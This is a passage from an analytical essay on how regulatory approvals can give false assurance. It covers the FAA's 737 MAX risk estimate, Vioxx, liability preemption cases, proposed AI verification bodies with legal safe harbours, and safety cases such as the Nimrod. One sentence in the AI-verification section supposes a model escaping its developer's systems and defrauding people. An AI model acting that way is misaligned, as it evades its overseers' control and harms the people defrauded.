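Only a small part of a 30-year risk falls within a few months. A rough calculation, not the FAA's, shows how small the danger could have looked. If 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, there would be about one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the seven months before the fix, they would fly about 233 aircraft-years, with a 2.5% chance of a crash. The table shows how this chance depends on the assumption about pilots.

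| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Predicted crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as the FAA assumed | 15.4 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

The FAA had little evidence for its figure of one in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that when he once needed a similar figure for a different analysis, the agency's pilots gave him very different estimates, and he settled on one in 100. In his view, the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

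Boeing had a reason to doubt that pilots would cope. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced the malfunction had crashed. Two flights can't establish a failure rate, and both took place before the directive, but they hardly support an estimate of one in 100.

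The National Academies panel recommended that the FAA account for uncertainty in its inputs, measure how crews actually respond and have outsiders check important analyses. It found only one recognised expert in the method at the agency. FAA managers refused to discuss the MAX calculation with the panel.

The FAA and Boeing defended the decision. Dickson said the agency had made the calculation to help decide how quickly to require a fix, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and both had followed the established process. The transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with that process, HSToday reported. This supports the officials more than the process, which let an unsupported guess about pilots determine the result.

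Dickson also testified in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers, he said the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive.

### From "one-off" to grounding

In January 2019 the FAA's Boeing office began its first detailed review of MCAS. In a draft dated 8 February, the office found no rule violations by Boeing and said the weaknesses it identified did not require corrective action. The office was partly reviewing its own certification work, and it never finished the report.

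On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, briefed Representatives Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen. The FAA called the Lion Air crash a "one-off" at that meeting, according to DeFazio, who led the House investigation. Bahrami later told committee staff that what the FAA learned about MCAS after the crash had not raised serious red flags for him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

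On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Other countries began to act before the United States did.

| Date in March 2019 | Groundings | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its own MAX aircraft | |
| 11 | China became the first country to order a grounding | Said it had no data on which to act, and let the MAX keep flying |
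| 12 | Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and others, then the European Union as a whole | Said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 | Canada | Grounded the MAX at 3 p.m. |

Fifty-one other regulators acted before the FAA. Some of the agency's own engineers had also recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked similar, David Shepardson of Reuters reported, citing an inspector general's review. On 12 March one engineer drafted a new risk analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The inspector general found that the analysis was incomplete and lacked detailed flight data, and that managers had not reviewed it. But the FAA told FlightGlobal that an analysis completed that day had supported its decision to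 ground the fleet.

Bahrami told committee staff what finally led to the grounding. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can operate. Bahrami walked to the office of the acting administrator, Dan Elwell, and told him they needed to ground the fleet.

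The FAA was asking for proof that the aircraft was dangerous, although Boeing had been required to prove it was safe before certification. The agency's December estimate may have made the danger harder to see. By the rough calculation above, it implied only about a 1% chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March. An official who believed that figure would have had reason to suspect some other cause when the second aircraft crashed, though the better conclusion was that the estimate was probably wrong.

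### Which causes fit the MAX

The reasons officials gave for the delay concerned data and pilots. The law explains little of it, because the FAA had the power to ground aircraft in an emergency, as it had done with the DC-10 in 1979, and it acted within hours once Bahrami was convinced. The risk of an aircraft shortage is also a weak explanation, at least in the United States, where airlines had only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service.

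The best evidence that combining the two jobs mattered is that the same office worked on certification and then found no violations. But Bahrami does not fit the theory that people defend their own decisions well. He left the FAA in 2013 for an aerospace trade association and returned in July 2017, after the MAX was certified, and the committee found that he had played no role in the certification. He may still have wanted to protect the agency's reputation, or he may have sincerely believed that pilots would cope.

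No other country's regulator grounded the MAX between the first crash in October and the second in March, although none of them had a stake in the FAA's reputation. They may have relied on the FAA's judgment, or they may also have found the evidence inconclusive. The four months in which every regulator let the aircraft fly therefore matter more than the FAA's two-day delay in following China.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX 9, a different version of the aircraft, during a flight. The agency grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. It may have learned from 2019, but a hole in the side of an aircraft is also easier to interpret than a software fault, and each aircraft could return to service once inspectors had checked its panel.

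### Vioxx: four years from signal to withdrawal

Drug regulators usually have weaker evidence than a crash provides. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. In 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, which was the drug's main selling point. But 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

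The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In April 2002, after months of negotiation with Merck, the FDA approved a label that described the heart attacks under "precautions" rather than the more prominent "warnings". The agency could not order safety changes to labels until Congress gave it that power in 2007. The legal explanation therefore fits Vioxx better than it fits the MAX.

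The FDA never revoked its approval of Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial in people with a history of colon polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking it as among those taking a placebo.

Graham testified to a Senate committee that November. He estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, a figure extrapolated from studies to the whole country. He said that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about high doses, and that one had argued he should change them because the FDA was not planning a warning. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, defended the agency at the same hearing.

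Graham also objected more generally to the FDA's standard of proof. He said the agency treated an approved drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not. The agency uses a similar statistical standard for a drug's benefits, and there it protects patients because a company with inconclusive results does not get approval. Applying the same standard to harms after approval exposes patients to the drug while the results remain inconclusive.

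He also argued that the office that had approved a drug should not decide what to do about its dangers. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that the FDA's safety staff share authority with the approving office over drugs already on sale. It did not recommend a separate safety agency. Shared authority would give the safety staff more than an advisory role and keep the knowledge of the reviewers who had studied the drug, but it could produce deadlock if the two offices disagreed.

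The Vioxx case fits Graham's account, but it doesn't prove that defensiveness caused the delay. An impartial official in 2001 could reasonably have wanted a placebo-controlled trial. It is harder to explain why nobody required a trial designed to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Health Canada took a decade to correct its OxyContin monograph, which is a clearer case of reluctance because changing a few sentences would not have deprived anyone of the drug.

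### The case for caution

Regulators have good reason not to act on every warning. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Larger studies found no such link. A regulator that withdrew the vaccine at the first warning would have exposed children to measles without any benefit.

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency review. They collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation of health or environmental risks, and judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 US response to swine flu, and restrictions prompted by fears about saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf corn blight. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled.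 They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

A case counted as a false alarm only if officials had acted against the risk and there was at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected harm did not exist. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the total.

The definition also excludes alarms that regulators never acted on, including the one about MMR. That makes sense for a study of over-regulation, but it removes the cases where caution about reversing an approval worked best. The review is good evidence that critics exaggerate how often regulation proves needless, but it can't show what share of early warnings about approved products are wrong, because nobody counted all the warnings.

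Reversing an approval can also cause deaths. A patient who loses an effective drug may get sicker or switch to something more dangerous. Some people who stopped taking Vioxx would have gone back to painkillers that cause more stomach bleeding. This argument is much weaker for the MAX, because airlines could have used older aircraft or cancelled flights. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but grounding the plane earlier would have saved the 157 people killed on the Ethiopian flight.

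Hindsight makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were. Investigators study the warnings that came before disasters, and rarely the ones that regulators examined and correctly set aside. By the FAA's estimate, waiting a few months for a fix to the 737 MAX was a modest risk, and the second crash might not have happened. But even without hindsight, the FAA can be criticized for basing its December 2018 prediction on a guess about how pilots would react, which it could have tested in a simulator before that crash.

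## Approval as a legal defence

Someone who believes a product injured her can sue the maker without waiting for a regulator. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This can bring out evidence that regulators never saw. For example, Purdue's former vice president said in a deposition that he recalled no studies of OxyContin's potential for abuse.

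The lawsuits over Vioxx (rofecoxib) exposed a difference between what Merck knew and what it told the FDA. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from those cases to reconstruct two trials in older people. In April 2001 an internal Merck analysis found significantly more deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx. The analysis that Merck sent the FDA that July counted only deaths during treatment or soon after it, which made the risk look smaller. It showed 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. The documents helped to explain the delay in recognising the harm, but they came out too late to shorten it because Merck had already withdrawn the drug.

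An approval can block a lawsuit, sometimes before discovery begins. Most claims about faulty products arise under state law, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a rule called preemption. Whether an approval blocks a claim depends on the wording of the federal statute, so the protection varies greatly between products.

### Devices and drugs

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal approval of a balloon catheter protected its maker from a lawsuit by Charles Riegel and his wife. The catheter had burst in 1996 while a doctor was using it to open Riegel's blocked artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure stated on its label. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.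 The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's fullest review, and the maker could not change the design or label without the agency's permission. The Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements, and that a jury's verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have added to them.

Devices that reach the market through clearance get much less protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a cleared pacemaker to go ahead because clearance mainly tests whether a device resembles an older one. The law therefore sensibly gives more protection to devices the FDA has examined more closely. Even the maker of a fully approved device can face a claim that it broke the FDA's rules.

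Federal law has no comparable clause for prescription drugs. Diana Levine lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that let it reach an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules let a drug company strengthen a warning before seeking approval, so Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have obeyed both state and federal law. To escape liability, it needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

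The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". But Phenergan's danger was already known, since the trial record included at least 20 earlier amputations.

A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court therefore barred claims that a generic maker should have added a warning. Patients injured by a generic cannot sue its maker over the warning, even though patients who suffered the same injury from the brand-name version, with the same label, can sue that version's maker.

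| Product | Leading case | Can an injured user sue over a missing warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | *Riegel* (2008) | Usually not, unless the maker broke a federal rule |
| Device cleared as similar to an older one | *Lohr* (1996) | Usually |
| Brand-name drug | *Wyeth* (2009) | Yes, unless the FDA would clearly have refused the warning |
| Generic drug | *PLIVA* (2011) | Usually not |
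| Pesticide | *Durnell* (2026) | Not if federal regulators approved the label without that warning |

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning in 1974 and had kept that position since. A Missouri jury decided Monsanto should have warned him anyway and awarded him $1.25 million. The US Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) overturned that result on 25 June by seven votes to two. Bayer, which owns Monsanto, was facing thousands of lawsuits from people who blame Roundup for their cancers, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

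Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion rests on FIFRA, the federal pesticide statute. States can generally regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does, and can even ban one outright (The Regulatory Review, *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, 2026). But FIFRA forbids them to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides agreed that a state-law duty to warn counts as a labelling requirement.

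The majority then decided whether the approved label was a federal requirement. Before approving a label, the EPA must determine that it contains every warning necessary to protect health, and the maker must then use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. The majority concluded that federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, and that Missouri could not require one. It considered *Riegel* decisive because the device statute has almost the same wording.

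Durnell objected that new evidence of danger might appear after an approval. The majority answered that FIFRA already deals with this. Manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects, and the EPA can demand more data and must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to change or cancel a registration and can go to court if it refuses.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. FIFRA forbids the sale of a "misbranded" pesticide, including one whose label lacks a necessary warning, and says that registration is no defence to that offence. In her view, approval is therefore good evidence that a label is adequate, but not proof, and Missouri's duty to warn was the same as the federal one. She also argued that lawsuits have an "information-forcing effect" because they push makers to track injuries.

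Her best example was another Roundup product, whose label the EPA approved in 1999 with no warning that the product could leak onto the user. The agency fined Monsanto for misbranding soon afterwards. An approved label can therefore be inadequate by the EPA's own standards. The majority relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not bring misbranding cases against companies that use the approved label, but that assurance is hard to reconcile with the fine.

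*Durnell* is a clear example of approval used as a legal defence, but it is doubtful whether the approval gave false assurance. The Court decided who controls Roundup's label, not whether Roundup causes cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as a probable carcinogen. The EPA reviewed it again and still judged it unlikely to cause cancer, as did regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union. The EPA's position is open to dispute, because a federal appeals court set aside the health findings in its 2020 review. Emails from earlier Roundup lawsuits show that Monsanto staff discussed ghostwriting scientific papers, which is a reason to trust some of the published research less but doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous.

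### How legal protection could launder a risk

Critics of preemption can argue that it turns an approval into risk laundering. Their argument needs five premises:

1. An approval covers only the dangers that the approver could have found at the time.
2. After the launch, the company is usually the first to hear of injuries, and it may lose money if it acts on them.
3. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to look for harm, and discovery shows outsiders what it found.
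4. Legal protection removes much of that threat.
5. Regulators do not make up for the loss.

If all five hold, the company can cite the approval in its defence when someone is hurt. The agency usually has immunity for its regulatory judgments, so neither is held liable and the injured person bears the loss.

The limits of approvals and companies' reluctance to report bad news are well documented, but the claim about lawsuits is weaker. The FDA had only cleared Philips' breathing machines, not approved them, so users could have sued throughout the decade in which the company withheld complaints about foam. Merck and Purdue had no immunity either. Liability can even discourage a company from investigating, because a worrying internal study may become a claimant's best evidence.

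The main dispute is whether regulators make up for the loss of lawsuits. The majority in *Durnell* listed real powers, but the duty to report depends on the company's honesty, and a petitioner has no general right to search the company's files. A regulator with enough staff to demand and read internal records could do much of what discovery does, but the FDA's trouble filling even a few recall posts suggests that many agencies lack that staff.

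Supporters of legal protection argue first that an expert agency can weigh a product's benefits to all its users against its harms, whereas a jury sees one injured person. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Riegel*, observing that the patients who benefited from a device are not represented in court. Juries in different states may also reach opposite conclusions about the same label. A company that fears liability in any state has a reason to warn of every suspected danger. Users may then overlook the serious warnings or give up a product that was helping them.

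A company also has a fair complaint if a court punishes it for using a label that the law required. That conflict may have been less severe in *Durnell* than the majority thought. Jackson found at least six occasions on which the EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. The majority answered that federal law still does not require a warning that the EPA merely allows.

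These arguments are strongest when the agency has studied the danger, as the EPA had with glyphosate and cancer, and much weaker when nobody tested for it or the company hid the evidence. The *Wyeth* rule comes closest to making this distinction, because it protects a company only if the regulator would clearly have refused the warning.

### Evidence on liability and product safety

A 1994 US law freed the makers of small aircraft from most liability once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that the chance of an accident fell when an aircraft passed that age, although it should have risen if lawsuits make products safer. Owners and pilots also behaved more cautiously, apparently because owners could no longer expect compensation from the maker.

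This is a good test of how users respond, but an 18-year-old aircraft was built long ago, so the study can't show whether protection leads a company to design a worse aircraft or to stop looking for a hidden fault.

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the available research and found no statistical evidence that liability had made products safer. Polinsky and Shavell argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give the makers of widely sold products strong reasons to be careful. But customers can punish a company only for harms they know about. Accident rates also don't measure how long people took to identify a cause, so these studies provide little evidence on whether lawsuits speed up detection.

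### Independent verification organisations for AI

Legislators are considering whether to attach legal protection to certificates for AI. Under the best-known proposal, a government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify that AI systems meet set safety outcomes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a detailed version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

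In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several competing verifiers, and developers of frontier models can choose whether to join. Each verifier publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies developers that meet them and audits those developers annually. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when somebody misuses its model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

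The protection would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own systems and defrauded people, or claims under statutes such as civil rights law. A developer would lose it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a verifier could withdraw it for non-compliance.

The developer would in effect be the verifier's customer. Ball draws on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which companies choose their regulator partly on cost and can switch to another. European implant makers had the same freedom, and it encouraged them to look for the least troublesome certifier. Ball's remedy is that if the commission revokes a negligent verifier's licence, every developer certified by that verifier loses protection. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

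That threat might work, but carrying it out would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. A commission would probably hesitate for much the same reasons regulators hesitate to withdraw a widely used product. Ball himself calls the mechanism a "blunt instrument".

Money could compromise verifiers even without corruption. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the AI developer Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Pooled funding would make a verifier's income depend less on satisfying any one client.

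### The dispute over what a certificate should give

Supporters of IVOs argue that governments can't keep up with AI and that companies can't be trusted to assess themselves. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a certificate as a "gold standard" seal that helps customers find safer systems. But the scheme is voluntary, and a seal alone may attract only companies that were already careful. Legal protection would give the others a reason to open their systems to inspection. A verifier could then find a fault before it hurt anyone, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after an injury.

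Ball adds that courts are a poor place to write the first safety standards for AI, because judges and juries have no special expertise and the facts of the first case would shape the rule. He reports that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also compares AI developers with power companies, which nobody expects to pay for their customers' crimes. The comparison is imperfect, because a power company can't tell what its customers are doing, while an AI developer can often monitor requests and train a model to refuse some of them.

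The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, supports careful assessment, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

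A narrow audit does more damage when passing it gives the developer a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal liability. Without that protection, a person harmed by something the auditor never checked can still sue the developer. A safe harbour that covers all misuse would block her claim even if the auditor had tested for a completely different kind of misuse.

Ball suggests softer versions that would reduce this problem. The safe harbour could stop at a set level of damage, such as $500 million, or become a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. A presumption would be better for detecting harm because the case could continue to discovery, but Ball expects some companies would decline to join.

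### From California's SB 813 to the 2026 bills

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have created a voluntary certification scheme for AI models and applications, but it stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to revive it with changes, including to the type of legal protection it offered. The state senate passed a version 31 to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor agreed in June to align SB 813 with AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors.

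Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how verifiers can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Most Californian laws take effect the following January, so the courts have not had a chance to decide how much weight to give a verifier's findings as a defence.

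Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs, and the General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires its recommendations by 1 November 2026. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Companies that pass earn what Fathom calls a "trusted market signal".

In June two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require verification for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the verifiers. It describes their task as auditing compliance with transparency rules, while Fathom expects them to test the models themselves. An audit of documents could easily miss a dangerous model whose paperwork was in order.

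The draft would also shield the verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A small verifier might not be able to get insurance without such a shield, and one that fears being sued by its clients may be reluctant to fail them. But a shield against claims from injured people would remove one of the few pressures on a careless verifier. Women with PIP implants, for example, were able to sue TÜV in the French courts.

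Some bills would protect developers in return for publishing documents, without involving a verifier. In Illinois, SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for disasters such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if it had published its safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish certain technical documents. Publishing plans can help outsiders spot problems, but it doesn't establish that the plans are adequate. These bills would therefore give legal protection on weaker evidence than an IVO certificate would provide.

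Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits. A New York bill would also make checks compulsory without shielding developers from liability, so injured people would keep whatever claims they have now. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to hire a verifier every year to report on whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 it would have to use a verifier accredited by the state. Penalties would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

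The New York verifier would see unredacted documents and would have to report any public statement about catastrophic risk that conflicted with its findings. That could expose a company that was reassuring the public while its own records showed a problem. The public would see only a summary, though the state's attorney general could inspect the whole report. The main weakness is that the verifier would measure the developer against its own plan, so a company could pass by keeping modest promises.

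## Safety cases: how an argument for safety can mislead

Verifiers of AI developers, like regulators of aircraft makers, often start from the company's own account of why its product is safe. In many industries that account is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A good safety case lets reviewers see which step to challenge, but because a safety case looks like a proof, a bad one can create more false assurance than raw test results would.

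### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the data, test results or analysis that supports the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

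Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone. A small safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: the drone can fly safely in today's wind.
- Supporting claim: the drone stays under control in winds of up to 30 km/h. The evidence is 200 test flights in steady 30 km/h wind without a loss of control.
- Supporting claim: today's wind is below 30 km/h. The evidence is a reading of 22 km/h at the launch site.
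- Argument: a drone that stays under control at 30 km/h will also do so at 22 km/h.

A defeater is a doubt that, if true, breaks one of these steps. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives one that fits this example: unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. Even if the reading at the launch site is accurate, the wind 100 metres up could be 40 km/h. The argument would then fail even though all the evidence is sound.

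The company could answer the defeater by measuring the wind at flying height, or it could narrow the claim to low flights. If it does neither, it should record the defeater as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable.

The test flights are also weaker evidence than they seem. A drone that lost control on 1.5% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 200 flights without an incident (0.985²⁰⁰). With that failure rate, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day would lose control of about 15 drones daily. And because all 200 flights took place in steady wind, they provide very little evidence about how the drone handles gusts.

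### Why industries adopted safety cases

Before 1974, British workplace safety depended mostly on detailed rules for particular industries, which officials wrote in response to accidents. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British armed forces' official guidance, explains that rule-writers could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead and left companies to work out how to meet them. Safety cases, which the nuclear industry had needed since 1965, became a common way for companies to show that they had done so.

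In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, saw a safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. Safety cases became compulsory for British offshore platforms in 1992.

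Safety cases make sense because the people who run a platform know it better than a visiting inspector does, and there may be no rule that covers a new design. They are attractive for AI for the same reasons, since it has few established technical standards. But the organisation arguing that the system is safe is usually the one that most wants to use or sell it.

### How a safety case creates false assurance

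An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring support for what one already believes. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The bias is worse when engineers write the safety case after they have finished the design. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, called this the "apologetic safety case". Admitting a danger at that stage would mean an expensive redesign, so the engineers look for reasons why each flaw doesn't matter.

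Producing the document can also become the goal. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are supposed to protect will ever read one. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also warns that complexity can give false comfort. He had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long, and an impressive chart can make people overconfident regardless of how good its reasoning is.

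Safety case authors may also treat a test that found no danger as proof that none exists. Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness when the test could not have found the danger. A long record without accidents can mislead in the same way, as it did with the Nimrod.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

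He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct low in the fuselage. The duct dated from about 1969. The manufacturer had added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

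The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

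The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several statements in the safety case that were simply wrong about the aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct | The area had neither |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
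| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak about once a fortnight |

The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, could probably have corrected most of these errors. But they had no part in the work, and very few knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because flights before the refuelling equipment was installed could not show whether the equipment was safe, and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s.

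Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. It is less certain that the bad one delayed recognition of the danger, since nobody had dealt with the hazard in the decades before there was a safety case. The document also could not have reassured crews who had never heard of it.

Its effect on officials was probably more important. In November 2004 part of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call". The ministry's team was still working on the safety case, so it had this warning while a hazard on its list was unresolved. Leaving the hazard open would have given somebody a reason to return to it, but rating it "tolerable" removed that reason.

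Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the services to keep them short and write them in-house, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected risk cases. The military manual still uses the term "safety case".

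### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Two years after the Nimrod review, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned the whole approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She used "safety case" narrowly to mean an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identified. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe has no particular reason to look for a flaw that would invalidate the argument.

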